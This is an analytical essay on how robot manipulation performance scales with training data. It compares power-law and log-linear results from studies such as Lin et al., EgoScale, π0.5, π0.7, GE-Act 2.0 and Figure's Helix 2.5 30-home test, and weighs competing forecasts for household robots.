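Here $N$ is the amount of training data, which researchers may count in environments, objects or hours. The constant $c$ sets the overall level of failure. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly failure falls, since multiplying $N$ by $k$ divides failure by $k^{\alpha}$. On a log-log plot, the law is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

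Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time after training in 32 environments, and its makers want 1%. Cutting failures tenfold takes $10^{1/\alpha}$ times as many environments. That means 320 environments if $\alpha = 1$, 3,200 if $\alpha = 0.5$, and 320 billion if $\alpha = 0.1$, which is many times the number of homes on Earth.

This calculation assumes that the failure rate can fall to zero. Suppose that three of the ten percentage points come from something that more environments cannot fix, such as a gripper with no sense of touch. Even with $\alpha = 1$, training in 320 environments would then leave the failure rate at 3.7%, and no number of environments would bring it down to 1%. A floor like this is hard to spot early. At 16 environments, the failure rate would be 17% with the floor and 20% without it, and it would take more than a thousand trials to tell them apart.

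### One task in many places

Much of the later work builds on *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025). They trained a separate policy for each task and measured how well it worked in rooms and with objects that were not in its training data. People recorded the demonstrations using a hand-held gripper, so they could collect data in different places without a robot. In one of the two main tasks, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug and set the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it put a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward.

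To separate the effect of varied objects from that of varied rooms, the team recorded 32 different objects in one room, then one object in 32 rooms, then 32 rooms with a different object in each. They trained policies on one, two, four and up to 32 of these objects, rooms or pairs, and tested them only on rooms or objects left out of training. Testers scored each step of the task and ran the policies in random order from each starting position. The robot made more than 15,000 runs across the whole project.

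The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law quite closely. The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.70 in both tasks for new objects. For new environments, it was 0.84 for pouring but only 0.47 for the mouse task. When both the object and the environment were new, it was 0.58 for pouring and 0.68 for the mouse task. Policies trained on 32 room-object pairs succeeded in 85% of pouring trials and 92.5% of mouse trials. The same method also worked for folding towels (87.5%) and unplugging chargers (90%), and four people collected the data for those two tasks in an afternoon.

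Extra demonstrations in the same places helped much less. Performance stopped rising at about 50 demonstrations per room-object pair, which meant 400 demonstrations for eight pairs, 800 for 16, and 1,600 for 32. Once the team had 16 rooms, recording more objects in each room also helped little. The team advises visiting as many rooms as possible and using one new object in each.

This is good evidence for the robot-data forecast's claim about variety. However, the policies' visual network had already learned from a large collection of ordinary images. When the team trained the same network from scratch on the demonstrations alone, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The steep improvement with more rooms therefore shows what robot data adds to a network already trained on ordinary images.

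Lin and colleagues extrapolate that the mouse policy would need 1,191 pairs to score 0.99. The same calculation with their fit for pouring gives about 3,200. Both numbers are uncertain because each line was fitted to six points, which the team considered too few to fit a floor. A score of 0.99 is also easier to reach than 99% success because the scores give partial credit. The pouring policy that succeeded 85% of the time, for example, scored 0.92. Other researchers have since found similar curves. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports a power law for tasks that need fine accuracy, and Physical Intelligence and Figure have plotted the performance of π0.5 and Helix 2.5 against the number of training homes.

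### Hundreds of thousands of hours

The companies are betting that such curves continue when one model learns from everything at once. Generalist published the largest test of this in November 2025 with GEN-0, the predecessor of GEN-1. It trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of object handling from homes, warehouses and workplaces. Models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) soon stopped improving however long they trained, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. The larger models' error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data.

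The stalled small models suggest that a curve may flatten because the network is too small to absorb the data. Anyone who cites a flat curve as evidence for the new-architecture forecast has to rule that out first. The model sizes Generalist tested place the threshold for absorbing the data only between one and six billion parameters, for one design and one dataset.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a project led by NVIDIA, tested human video instead. They gathered 20,854 hours of first-person recordings from nearly 10,000 scenes and used software to estimate how the wrists and fingers moved. They trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then fine-tuned each on a small set of robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task. The five tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average task completion score rose from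 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting people's movements in videos held back from training fell almost exactly along this line:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

The paper defines $D$ as hours, but the predicted error would then be negative at 20,000 hours. The formula gives sensible values if $D$ is in thousands of hours. The relationship is log-linear, so each doubling of the data reduces error by the same amount, whereas under a power law it would reduce error by the same share. The trend must eventually bend, because it would otherwise reach zero error at about three million hours. At the rate Figure reports, its app would collect that much data in ten weeks, so researchers may soon see where the trend bends.

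Other teams have also found smooth improvement. *IronMind* (2026), which uses a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, reports that error falls log-linearly as human video increases from 250 to 10,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. *Motus2* (2026) reports a log-linear fall for a world model between 2,000 and 20,000 hours. Since standard policies and predictive models both improve smoothly with more human video, this pattern does little to distinguish the robot-data forecast from the new-architecture forecast.

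*Motus2* gives more telling evidence about web video by comparing three versions of its model, all fine-tuned on the same robot data for five tasks that needed fingers, such as screwing in a light bulb. The version that started as an ordinary video generator never succeeded. The version that had also learned from first-person human video succeeded 51% of the time, and a further stage of robot training raised this to 84%. General video had evidently not taught the model how to use a hand, though the multimodal-scaling camp could answer that a much larger general model might have learned it.

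### From prediction error to success

Most of the smooth curves plot validation loss, the error in predicting recorded movements that the model did not train on. Researchers like this measure because it is precise and needs no robot. Lin and colleagues found that it often did not track real performance, so they scored real runs instead, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that it tracked performance closely.

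A model's prediction loss might not match how well the robot performs. The loss averages over every moment of a recording, and when someone picks up a mug, the hand spends most of its time travelling, so a model can get better at predicting the travel while the robot still closes its fingers too early. The loss also penalises a robot for reaching around the left side of a lamp if the person in the recording went around the right. Finally, the recordings show people doing the task well, whereas a robot has to deal with situations that its own mistakes create.

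The agreement that Zheng and colleagues report comes from five models trained on different amounts of data. Both measures improved with each increase in data, so they were bound to correlate strongly. A harder test would be whether the loss can identify the better of two different recipes. Generalist's comparison of eight pretraining datasets gives some reason to doubt that it can. Combining two styles of recording from one supplier gave a larger prediction error than either style alone on all three groups of tasks. But the combination beat both styles on a second measure, which checks whether the model's predictions stay close to what people did. An engineer would therefore choose different data depending on the measure used.

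Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, which are better evidence than its loss curves. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often after fine-tuning on only 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, which reached 99% in some cases, came from models with both full pretraining and over 550 hours of task data, so pretraining reduced the need for task data but did not remove it. *IronMind* reports that larger budgets improved reaching and grasping in open-loop tests, where the model predicts movements but no robot carries them out. Those gains are weaker evidence about whether the robot would hold on to the mug.

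### When human video helps

The value of human video may depend on what else the model has learned. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They pretrained versions of π0.5 on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data. They then fine-tuned each version twice, once on robot demonstrations of a related task and once on those demonstrations plus human video. The 14 hours of video showed things missing from the robot data, such as a new kitchen or the rule of sorting eggs into cartons by colour.

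The human video did not help models with none or a quarter of the robot pretraining, but it clearly helped those with three quarters or more. In the fully pretrained model, it raised success at tidying a spice rack in the new kitchen from 32% to 71%, and accuracy at sorting eggs from 57% to 78%. More robot pretraining alone did little for egg sorting, because no robot had demonstrated the sorting rule. If this pattern holds generally, developers would need to pay for varied robot recordings before cheap human recordings become useful.

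The threshold of varied robot pretraining needed before human video helps may not hold at larger scales. Zheng and colleagues got steady gains from human video without any varied robot pretraining, but they used over a thousand times as much video and put it at the start of training. Yan, in *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, quotes Generalist as saying that GEN-1's base model learned from no robot data, only from data collected by devices that people wore. An experiment that varied the amounts of human and robot data together could show whether enough human video removes the threshold.

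Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, found what looks like the opposite pattern, with the benefit of human video shrinking as robot data grew. They added 28 hours of video of people cooking naturally to robot demonstrations of six tasks. The video raised average success from 12% to 42% with three training environments for the robot, from 33% to 54% with five, and from 54% to 66% with ten. Adding video to five environments therefore helped about as much as doubling them to ten. However, the two studies varied different things. Li and colleagues added demonstrations of the task they tested, which left less to learn from the video, whereas Kareer and colleagues added variety from other tasks, which seems to help a model relate human hands to grippers.

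The quality of the recordings matters as well as their number. In the same study, training on 28 hours of everyday video gave 42% success, while 145 hours of laboratory video gave 19%. Li and colleagues attributed the difference to the variety of scenes. When they replaced hand measurements made from several camera angles with estimates from a single camera, success with the everyday video fell to 25%. Most of the video that companies could gather cheaply has the weaker, single-camera labels.

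*LAPT-Scale* (2026) shows that the way human video is labelled can affect whether a robot benefits from more of it. A robot trained without human video succeeded 55% of the time on three tasks. With 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 hours of video labelled with hand motions, it succeeded 58%, 75% and 55% of the time. When the labels were instead codes that a network had learned for the motion in the videos, it succeeded 63%, 80% and 85% of the time. Each figure comes from 60 trials, so the small differences mean little, but the 30-point gap at 5,000 hours is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who saw only the results for hand-motion labels might have concluded that adding more human video had stopped helping.

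### Where more data stopped helping

The clearest plateau is in folding clothes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, released a large dataset of two-armed housework and trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on it. The robot succeeded 34% of the time with 30 hours of folding demonstrations, 84% with 120 hours, and 82% with 160 hours.

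Xu and colleagues conclude that the robot had learned all it could from expert demonstrations. They argue that its remaining failures start in situations that arise only from its own errors and never appear in expert recordings. This is plausible and fits the small improvement that Lin and colleagues got from repeated demonstrations. But a single data point is weak evidence for a plateau. Failures fell from 66% to 16% as the data quadrupled, which implies an $\alpha$ of about 1. If that slope had continued, success at 160 hours would have been 88%. Distinguishing 82% from 88% reliably takes about 250 trials.

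The researchers then tried training on human corrections. A person watched the robot work, took over whenever it went wrong, and then handed control back. The corrections went into the next round of training. Three rounds raised the success rate of a different version of the model from 58% to 74%, 82% and then 93%. The robot-data camp can fairly count corrections as recorded action, but unlike video of people doing chores, they can come only from a robot that already works fairly well. The corrections also came from the robot's failures in the test environment, so the gain may not carry over to other homes.

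*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three pretraining sets of equal size, all drawn from a collection of a million demonstrations. After fine-tuning on four test tasks, the model pretrained on a sample of the whole collection scored 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the one pretrained only on the tasks most relevant to the test and 0.33 for the one pretrained on few scenes. Variety of scenes mattered more than variety of skills when the surroundings changed.

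Pretraining on many types of robot turned out to be unnecessary. A model pretrained on one type adapted to new types about as well as one pretrained on 22, and better once it had more than 250 examples per task from the new robot. The single-robot data was also more consistent, so the comparison partly reflects data quality. Kareer and colleagues, by contrast, found that data from other robots made human video more useful.

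Variation in how fast people moved hurt performance. If two people follow the same path at different speeds, a policy that predicts actions over a fixed length of time is trained on two different answers for the same image. Shi and colleagues evened out the speeds in the pretraining and fine-tuning data, and the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as it would have with 2.5 times the pretraining data.

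### From one task to a hundred

A household robot needs many skills, but performance has risen most steeply with data in robots that learned only one. The best published test of general ability is in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by the research team of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. The team trained a world action model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data and tried each version on 100 tasks, including pouring, stacking and closing zips. The rooms, lighting and individual objects were new, and the team did no fine-tuning for the tasks. Success rates on the main robot rose with each increase in data, from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%.

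The table compares this with the other studies. Lin et al. and Shi et al. published their exponents. The others come from fitting the power law to the first and last results in the range shown. Where a study used scores, "failure" means the shortfall from a perfect score.

| Study | What grew | Test | α | Data needed to halve failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Folding data, 30 to 120 hours | Folding clothes | 1.0 | 2 times |
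| Lin and colleagues | Rooms, objects or both | One task per policy | 0.47–0.84 | 2.3 to 4.4 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | Human video, 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Five tasks, after fine-tuning | 0.29 | 11 times |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | Mostly robot data, 300 to 30,000 hours | 100 tasks, no fine-tuning | 0.086 | About 3,000 times |
| Shi and colleagues | Pretraining demonstrations, up to a million | Four tasks, after fine-tuning | 0.08 | About 6,000 times |

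The rows measure different things, but their slopes differ too much to ignore. An investor who applied the slope for folding clothes to general housework would underestimate the cost by a factor of more than a thousand. At first glance, this supports the new-architecture forecast, because a curve as shallow as the one for housework is almost as bad in practice as a flat one.

*GE-Act 2.0* probably understates how steeply robot performance generally rises with training data. All four versions started from the same components, pretrained on more than 30,000 hours of video and robot movement, so even the "300-hour" version had learned from far more than 300 hours of data. The team also capped the training time, which may have left the largest version undertrained.

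Averaging over tasks can also hide abrupt gains in individual skills. The robot never managed to straighten an object when trained on 5,000 hours of data or less, but succeeded 30% of the time with 30,000. If many skills stay at zero until the data passes some threshold, the average will improve slowly at first, then faster as the robot begins to succeed at more of them. This fits the values of $\alpha$ between neighbouring amounts of data, which were 0.05, then 0.04, then 0.15. One steep step is not enough to establish a trend, but it is the opposite of the flattening that the new-architecture forecast implies.

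The AgiBot team also counted how much data each skill had. The robot succeeded at wiping a surface 77% of the time after 824 hours of wiping examples, but at sweeping, a similar motion, only 3% of the time after 65 hours. With 16 hours of examples, it failed all 240 attempts to open or close a zip. Across 19 groups of skills, those with ten times as much data had about seven times the odds of success. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of extra recordings, because common skills may also be easier. As the whole collection grew a hundredfold, success at passing an object from hand to hand rose from 34% to 70%, which is about a doubling of the odds for each tenfold increase. Even so, the pattern suggests that a company would gain more from recording neglected chores than from recording more of the skills it already covers well.

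### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known argument that robot data will take too long to collect comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken most of a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much training data for robots as chatbots have would take about 100,000 years.

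He doubts that simulators or internet video will fill the gap. Simulators get contact and friction slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Internet video is plentiful, but software cannot recover precise finger movements from it.

Data collection has sped up a great deal since Goldberg wrote. Generalist said in late 2025 that it was adding over 10,000 hours a week, or about 60 years of recordings every year, and declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". At the rate of Figure's app, one company would collect Goldberg's total of 100,000 years, as unfiltered video, in about 56 years. Jang, in *world models for robotics*, expects a model trained on 100 million hours of first-person video within a few years, which would be about a ninth of that total. Almost all of this data is recordings of people, so it answers Goldberg only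 if human video can stand in for robot data. Zheng and colleagues show that robots can learn a good deal even from rough estimates of hand movement. However, the losses that Li and colleagues measured with single-camera labels show that Goldberg was right to worry about precision.

A second reply is that the contributions of different data sources can multiply. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, sets a target of two trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. It assumes that a robot yields ten useful tokens a second and does something worth recording a tenth of the time, so one robot would need about 70,000 years and a fleet of 1,000 would need 70. If every year of robot data can support ten years of simulation and ten of human video, the essay divides the 70 years by ten twice to get 0.7 years.

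Dividing twice assumes that the two benefits multiply. If they only add, each robot-year comes with 20 more years of data, and the fleet needs 3.3 years. That is still short, so the answer depends mainly on whether a year of simulated data is as useful as a year of real robot data. The essay concedes that it may not be if the hard part of robotics is the contact between a gripper and the world.

Both sides take their target of a hundred thousand years of data from language models, but there is no strong reason to think that robots need the same amount. The target may be too high, because a robot built on a VLM does not have to learn from its own recordings what a mug is for, and Lin and colleagues taught a robot two new tasks with an afternoon's data. For general skills, it might equally be too low. A hundred thousand years is 877 million hours, about 29,000 times the largest collection in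 *GE-Act 2.0*. With that much data, the robot would still fail 23% of the time if the average slope of that paper's curve held, or 12% if the steeper final slope held. Neither figure is reliable so far beyond the measured range.

Goldberg agrees with critics such as It Can Think that data will work in the end. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* says that data will solve robotics "eventually", and that remote-controlled demonstrations will run out first. Goldberg proposes combining learning with traditional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can then collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from robots sorting packages.

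Such a cycle is hard to start in homes. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, because a robot must already be useful before anyone will let it work and learn. Package sorting avoids this by keeping the task and the surroundings nearly constant while the objects change. But new surroundings improved performance most in the studies by Lin and Shi, so 22 years in sorting centres may teach a robot little about living rooms. Goldberg expects companies to expand step by step into related skills, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting packages to stacking them.

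## Household tasks in homes the robot has never seen

A robot may fail at a chore in an unfamiliar home because the home is unfamiliar, or because it does the chore badly everywhere. Most of the scaling studies tested a few short tasks while varying the rooms and objects. Physical Intelligence and Figure sent robots into whole homes to make beds, clear kitchens and pick up toys. They also retrained some of their policies with individual ingredients removed, which gives some idea of what the successes depended on.

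### Four kinds of novelty

A new home brings new rooms, furniture and lighting. A new object might be a mug of a different shape, or a kind of object the robot has never handled, such as a pill bottle. A task is new when no training recording shows it, and a robot is new when all the recordings of the task come from other bodies. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), announcing the model of that name, notes that every home is different, so a robot has to generalise at many levels. Some researchers want a model to handle all these kinds of novelty at once. *RDT2* presents a model trained on over 10,000 hours of hand-held demonstrations and meant to cope with new homes, objects, instructions and robot arms.

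The tests of π0.5, its successor π0.7 and Figure's Helix 2.5 are each narrower than that.

| Test | Home | Objects | Task | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms | New | New | Familiar | Familiar |
| π0.5, fetching a named object | New | Some of unfamiliar kinds | Familiar | Familiar |
| π0.7, following a series of instructions | New | Mixed | Mixed | Familiar |
| π0.7, folding shirts | Not the point of the test | Not the point of the test | Familiar from other robots | New to folding |
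| π0.7, loading an air fryer | New | Similar appliances in other data | New | Familiar |
| Helix 2.5, three chores | New | New | Familiar | Familiar |

### What the forecasts imply about unfamiliar homes

The most useful quantity here is the gap between success rates in the two kinds of home:

$$G = S_{\text{familiar}} - S_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

A robot that succeeds 60% of the time in homes it trained in and 56% of the time elsewhere has a gap $G$ of only four points, but it fails too often for most people to buy it. To measure $G$, a company needs a control policy trained on recordings of the test homes.

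No camp has published a number for $G$, so these predictions are inferred. If the robot-data forecast is right, the gap should shrink as the recordings cover more homes, until recordings from the test home add nothing. The multimodal-scaling forecast implies that much of the gap comes from failing to recognise things or to work out what to do with them. If so, removing what a policy learned from the web should widen the gap, and a better general model should narrow it. If the simulation forecast is right, training in virtual homes should narrow the gap about as much as training in real ones. Neither company tested this, although Ai2 has compared its simulation-trained MolmoBot with π0.5. The new-architecture forecast implies that the gap will stay large for policies that copy movements, however many homes they learn from, and that adding a model of the consequences of actions would reduce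 it without more data.

### How many homes π0.5 needed

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues took the view that nobody could record enough robot data to cover every long chore in every plausible home, so they mixed many kinds of data. They started with a vision-language model already trained on web data and trained it further on about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. They added recordings of fixed arms in a wider range of homes, recordings of many kinds of robot in laboratories, labels that split chores into steps, and web data such as captions and questions about pictures. Only 2.4% of the examples in this first phase showed mobile robots doing household tasks. A second phase concentrated on the recordings from homes and added examples in which people talked a robot through a chore one step at a time.

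When it runs, π0.5 first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask and $a$ the movements. The part that moves the arms takes the subtask as input but not the original instruction, so the researchers could replace the planner without changing the motor skills.

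They tested the policy in three real homes and, for most comparisons, in mock kitchens and bedrooms. The four chores were putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. The training data included all four chores but none of these rooms. Scores gave partial credit. With four dishes, for example, the robot earned one point for picking up each dish and another for getting it into the sink, so a robot that lifted every dish but dropped it before reaching the sink would score 50%.

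Black and colleagues measured the effect of variety by training versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version used the same number of distinct samples, so training on more locations did not mean training on more data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as a control trained on the test homes themselves, so $G$ was close to zero.

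This is the best evidence in the dispute that variety can close the gap, and it favours the robot-data forecast. But each policy had only about 40 runs, so the test could easily have missed a difference of several points. All the versions had also been trained on data from the fixed arms in other homes, so even the "three-location" robot's training data covered many more than three locations.

The team also trained a policy only on recordings from the test homes, skipping the pretraining on other data. It did significantly worse than the full recipe, so much of what the robot needed in a given kitchen evidently came from that other data.

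In ablations, removing the training data from either the fixed arms in homes or the laboratory robots lowered performance significantly, and removing both lowered it further. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the four chores on average. But when the robot had to pick a named object out of five on a counter, the policy trained without web data did significantly worse with kinds of object absent from the robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. That policy also chose worse subtasks.

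A reasonable summary of these results is that the robot learns what things are from web data and how to move them from robot data. But the experiment understates the web's contribution, because even the version "without web data" started from a VLM pretrained on web data. It lacked only the further web examples mixed in during robot training. Measuring the whole contribution would require starting from random weights.

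The planner comparison gives less support to the multimodal-scaling forecast. GPT-4, given a description of the task and a list of common subtasks, was the worst planner the team tried. π0.5's own planner did better than even a human expert who chose the subtasks, probably because it had learned which commands the robot's arms could carry out. Neither GPT-4 nor the expert could learn this from general experience. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about current models.

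In some homes, the robot still failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles or cabinets that were stiff. Sometimes its own arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes it opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. Training in more homes might fix the trouble with handles. The hidden spill looks more like a memory problem, which the team proposed to address by giving the model a longer context.

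### New robots and new tasks

Physical Intelligence followed in April 2026 with *π0.7*, in which Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a policy that learns from failures and clumsy attempts as well as good demonstrations. It can do this because each recording is labeled with its speed, quality and any mistakes. At run time, the operators ask for a fast, high-quality, error-free performance. The policy can also take as input a generated picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

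In four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than π0.5 did. The sequences included tidying, opening furniture and wiping up spills. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is so broad that they struggle to tell how new any instruction is. Claims about new tasks will get harder to check as datasets grow, because checking them requires searching the data for near matches.

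Shirt folding was the clearest test of transfer to a different robot. Nearly all the company's folding data came from a pair of light arms. The test used two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table. The company had collected no folding data with them. π0.7 folded the shirt in 80% of trials. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote control but had never folded a shirt with these arms, managed 80.6%. π0.7 also used a different motion on the bigger arms. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits them, while people steering the light arms tend to approach it at an angle.

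The UR5e was new only to folding, because the company had already recorded other tasks with the same pair of arms, such as putting a bag in a backpack. The policy therefore had to combine a robot and a skill that it had trained on separately. Most policies still can't do this, and the result suggests that recordings from cheap robots can help train expensive ones. A harder test would use a fleet of robots that the policy had never trained on.

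π0.7 could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer when simply told to cook it. A person had to talk it through the steps: grasp the handle, open the fryer, pick up the potato, put it in, close the fryer. The team then trained a planner on these spoken instructions, and with that planner π0.7 did about as well without the person. The task has attracted attention as a case of a robot doing something nobody taught it. No robot episode in the company's own data showed the task, although human videos and outside datasets included similar appliances in other contexts.

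A human supplied the plan, so the novelty lay in carrying out each step with an unfamiliar appliance. This division of labour fits the multimodal-scaling forecast fairly well, since a current general model can easily write such a plan. It also fits the robot-data forecast, because π0.5 and π0.6 followed the plan very poorly under the same coaching.

Two ablations help to explain the improvement. In the first, the team trained one version without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The version that lost the variety did much worse on short unseen tasks, even though both had the same amount of data. In the second, on laundry, the team trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings. Adding the poorer recordings kept improving performance when the data had quality labels, but could make the robot worse when it didn't. A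 forecaster could easily mistake that decline for the limit of imitation when the cause is missing labels.

The training data for π0.7 showed food going from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way. The model succeeded at the reverse task only when it was given pictures from an image generator that had learned mostly from the web. Supporters of multimodal scaling and supporters of learning by prediction can both cite this result as support.

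### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran the largest test. The company's founder, Brett Adcock, wrote on 17 September 2026 that it had rented 30 homes in the Bay Area, and he called work in unseen places the holy grail of robotics (Adcock, 2026). Figure's write-up, "Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization", covers 420 trials by a humanoid robot, 140 for each of three chores. 박 (2026) transcribes the results in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on the PyTorch Korea forum.

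The robot got no partial credit. To tidy a living room, it had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket. To fold towels, it had to fold four and put them all in a basket. To make a bed, it had to bring two pillows and both corners of the duvet to the head of the bed and flatten the duvet. It had a minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. A trial also ended in failure if a person had to step in for safety.

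Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It bought the test toys, towels and bedding separately, used an AI model to check that none of them appeared in the task data, and had people review that check. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes. Figure had tuned a separate policy for each chore on data from other places, so "zero-shot" did not apply to the chores. Each policy stayed fixed across all 30 homes, and Figure did not use the test results to choose which version to run.

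Figure compared two versions of each policy. One learned only from the task data. The other learned first from Index, the company's collection of recordings of people at work, and then from the same task data.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
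| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall starting rate as 9%, but the counts come to 8.3%.

All-or-nothing scoring makes such changes look bigger. Suppose the robot has the same chance $p$ of clearing each toy, independently of the others. It clears all 14 toys with probability $p^{14}$, so a 40% success rate means $p \approx 0.94$ and a 5% success rate means $p \approx 0.81$. On this rough model, Index cut failures per toy from 19% to 6%. The same calculation for four towels shows failures per towel falling from 46% to 11%. These three- to fourfold reductions in errors are large, but smaller than the eightfold rise in tidy rooms. The results also can't be compared directly with those of π0.5, which was scored with partial credit. Under that scoring, 5% and 40% would have been nearer 81% and 94%.

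Other roboticists were unimpressed. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that Tony Zhao, the head of Sunday Robotics, pointed to Figure's 183 failures and wrote that useful work needs both generalisation and reliability. His own company reported folding 778 of 785 garments. 极客公园 notes that each Sunday trial was a single garment, while each Figure trial was four towels and a basket. At Sunday's rate, four garments in a row would succeed about 96% of the time if the attempts were independent, so the difference in scoring does not fully explain the difference in reliability, though differences in the garments and surroundings might.

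Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, went further. He argued that Figure's own numbers prove that imitation learning does not generalise, because a system that generalises works in a new place every time. That definition combines the two kinds of failure that $G$ is meant to separate. If Helix 2.5 also failed 44% of the time in the homes where Figure recorded the task data, the failures would reflect difficulty with the chores, since being in an unfamiliar home would not have raised the failure rate.

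Figure did not run its 420 trials in familiar homes, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports a relevant comparison with Helix 02, which had learned the same task from data collected where it was tested. Its successor, Helix 2.5, reached a comparable success rate with half as much task data. This counts only moderately against Ensslen, because the two systems differ in more than their familiarity with the surroundings.

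### What the Index comparison isolates

Within each chore, Figure changed only the pretraining and kept the network design, task data, training settings and test conditions the same. The ablation is unusually clean for a company announcement, and an effect of 48 percentage points needs an explanation. Human recordings clearly helped a humanoid do whole-body chores in new homes, which should weaken Goldberg's doubt that video of people could supply what robots need. Physical Intelligence found that human video helped π0.5 only after varied robot pretraining, but Figure's result fits badly with treating that as a general rule, because Index was the only pretraining Helix 2.5 had.

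Figure's ablation does not show whether Index is better than web pretraining, because both versions started from random weights rather than from a VLM. Figure's results do not cover web pretraining alone or web pretraining combined with Index.

| Starting point | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 8% | 56% |
| Pretrained VLM | Not reported | Not reported |

The empty cells matter most for the dispute. If a policy that started from a VLM reached 50% without Index, web data and human recordings would be largely interchangeable, and Figure would be paying for recordings it could have replaced at almost no cost. If it reached 15%, the robot-data camp would have its strongest result so far. The lower right-hand cell would test Generalist's claim that vision-language training is a crutch. A score no better than 56% would support the claim, and 75% would suggest that robots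 need both.

There is some reason to think the figure missing from the left cell would be well above 8%. A large network trained only on a modest set of task recordings is a weak baseline. Lin and colleagues' pouring policy, for instance, scored close to zero unless its visual network was first trained on ordinary images, even though pouring is much simpler than tidying a living room.

Nobody has yet produced the missing result by accident, either. Helix 02 started from a VLM, but Figure compared it with Helix 2.5 in a test where the surroundings, the amount of task data and the model generation all changed at once.

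Index also combines video and recorded hand and body motions with text captions for every recording. Figure counts 373 tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 environments in each 1,000 hours. A network trained on Index learns from thousands of kitchens and bedrooms what a pillow looks like as well as how to lift one. Figure could test how much of the gain came from movement by training a third version on the same videos and captions without the motions. If that version also reached 50%, the useful part of Index would be its pictures, and the multimodal-scaling camp could reasonably cite the result as support for its view.

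The chores were not new to the pretraining either. 腾讯科技 reports Figure's statement that none of the three made up more than 1.90% of Index. At the upload rate Figure reports, 1.90% of a single day's uploads is about 820 hours, so the robot could have learned from many examples of towel folding before it saw the task data.

The result may also partly support the simulation forecast. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the earlier robot's lowest-level controller learned entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. If Helix 2.5 inherited that controller, both versions in the ablation would have used it, and comparing them could not show how much it contributed.

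### Figure's human-to-robot scaling curve

To test how the amount of Index data affects performance, Figure trained four models on nested portions of it, each twice the size of the last, and kept the model size and the later robot training fixed. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure used the results from the three smaller portions to predict the error for the largest, and the prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four portions. The company calls this the first human-to-robot scaling law measured on a humanoid.

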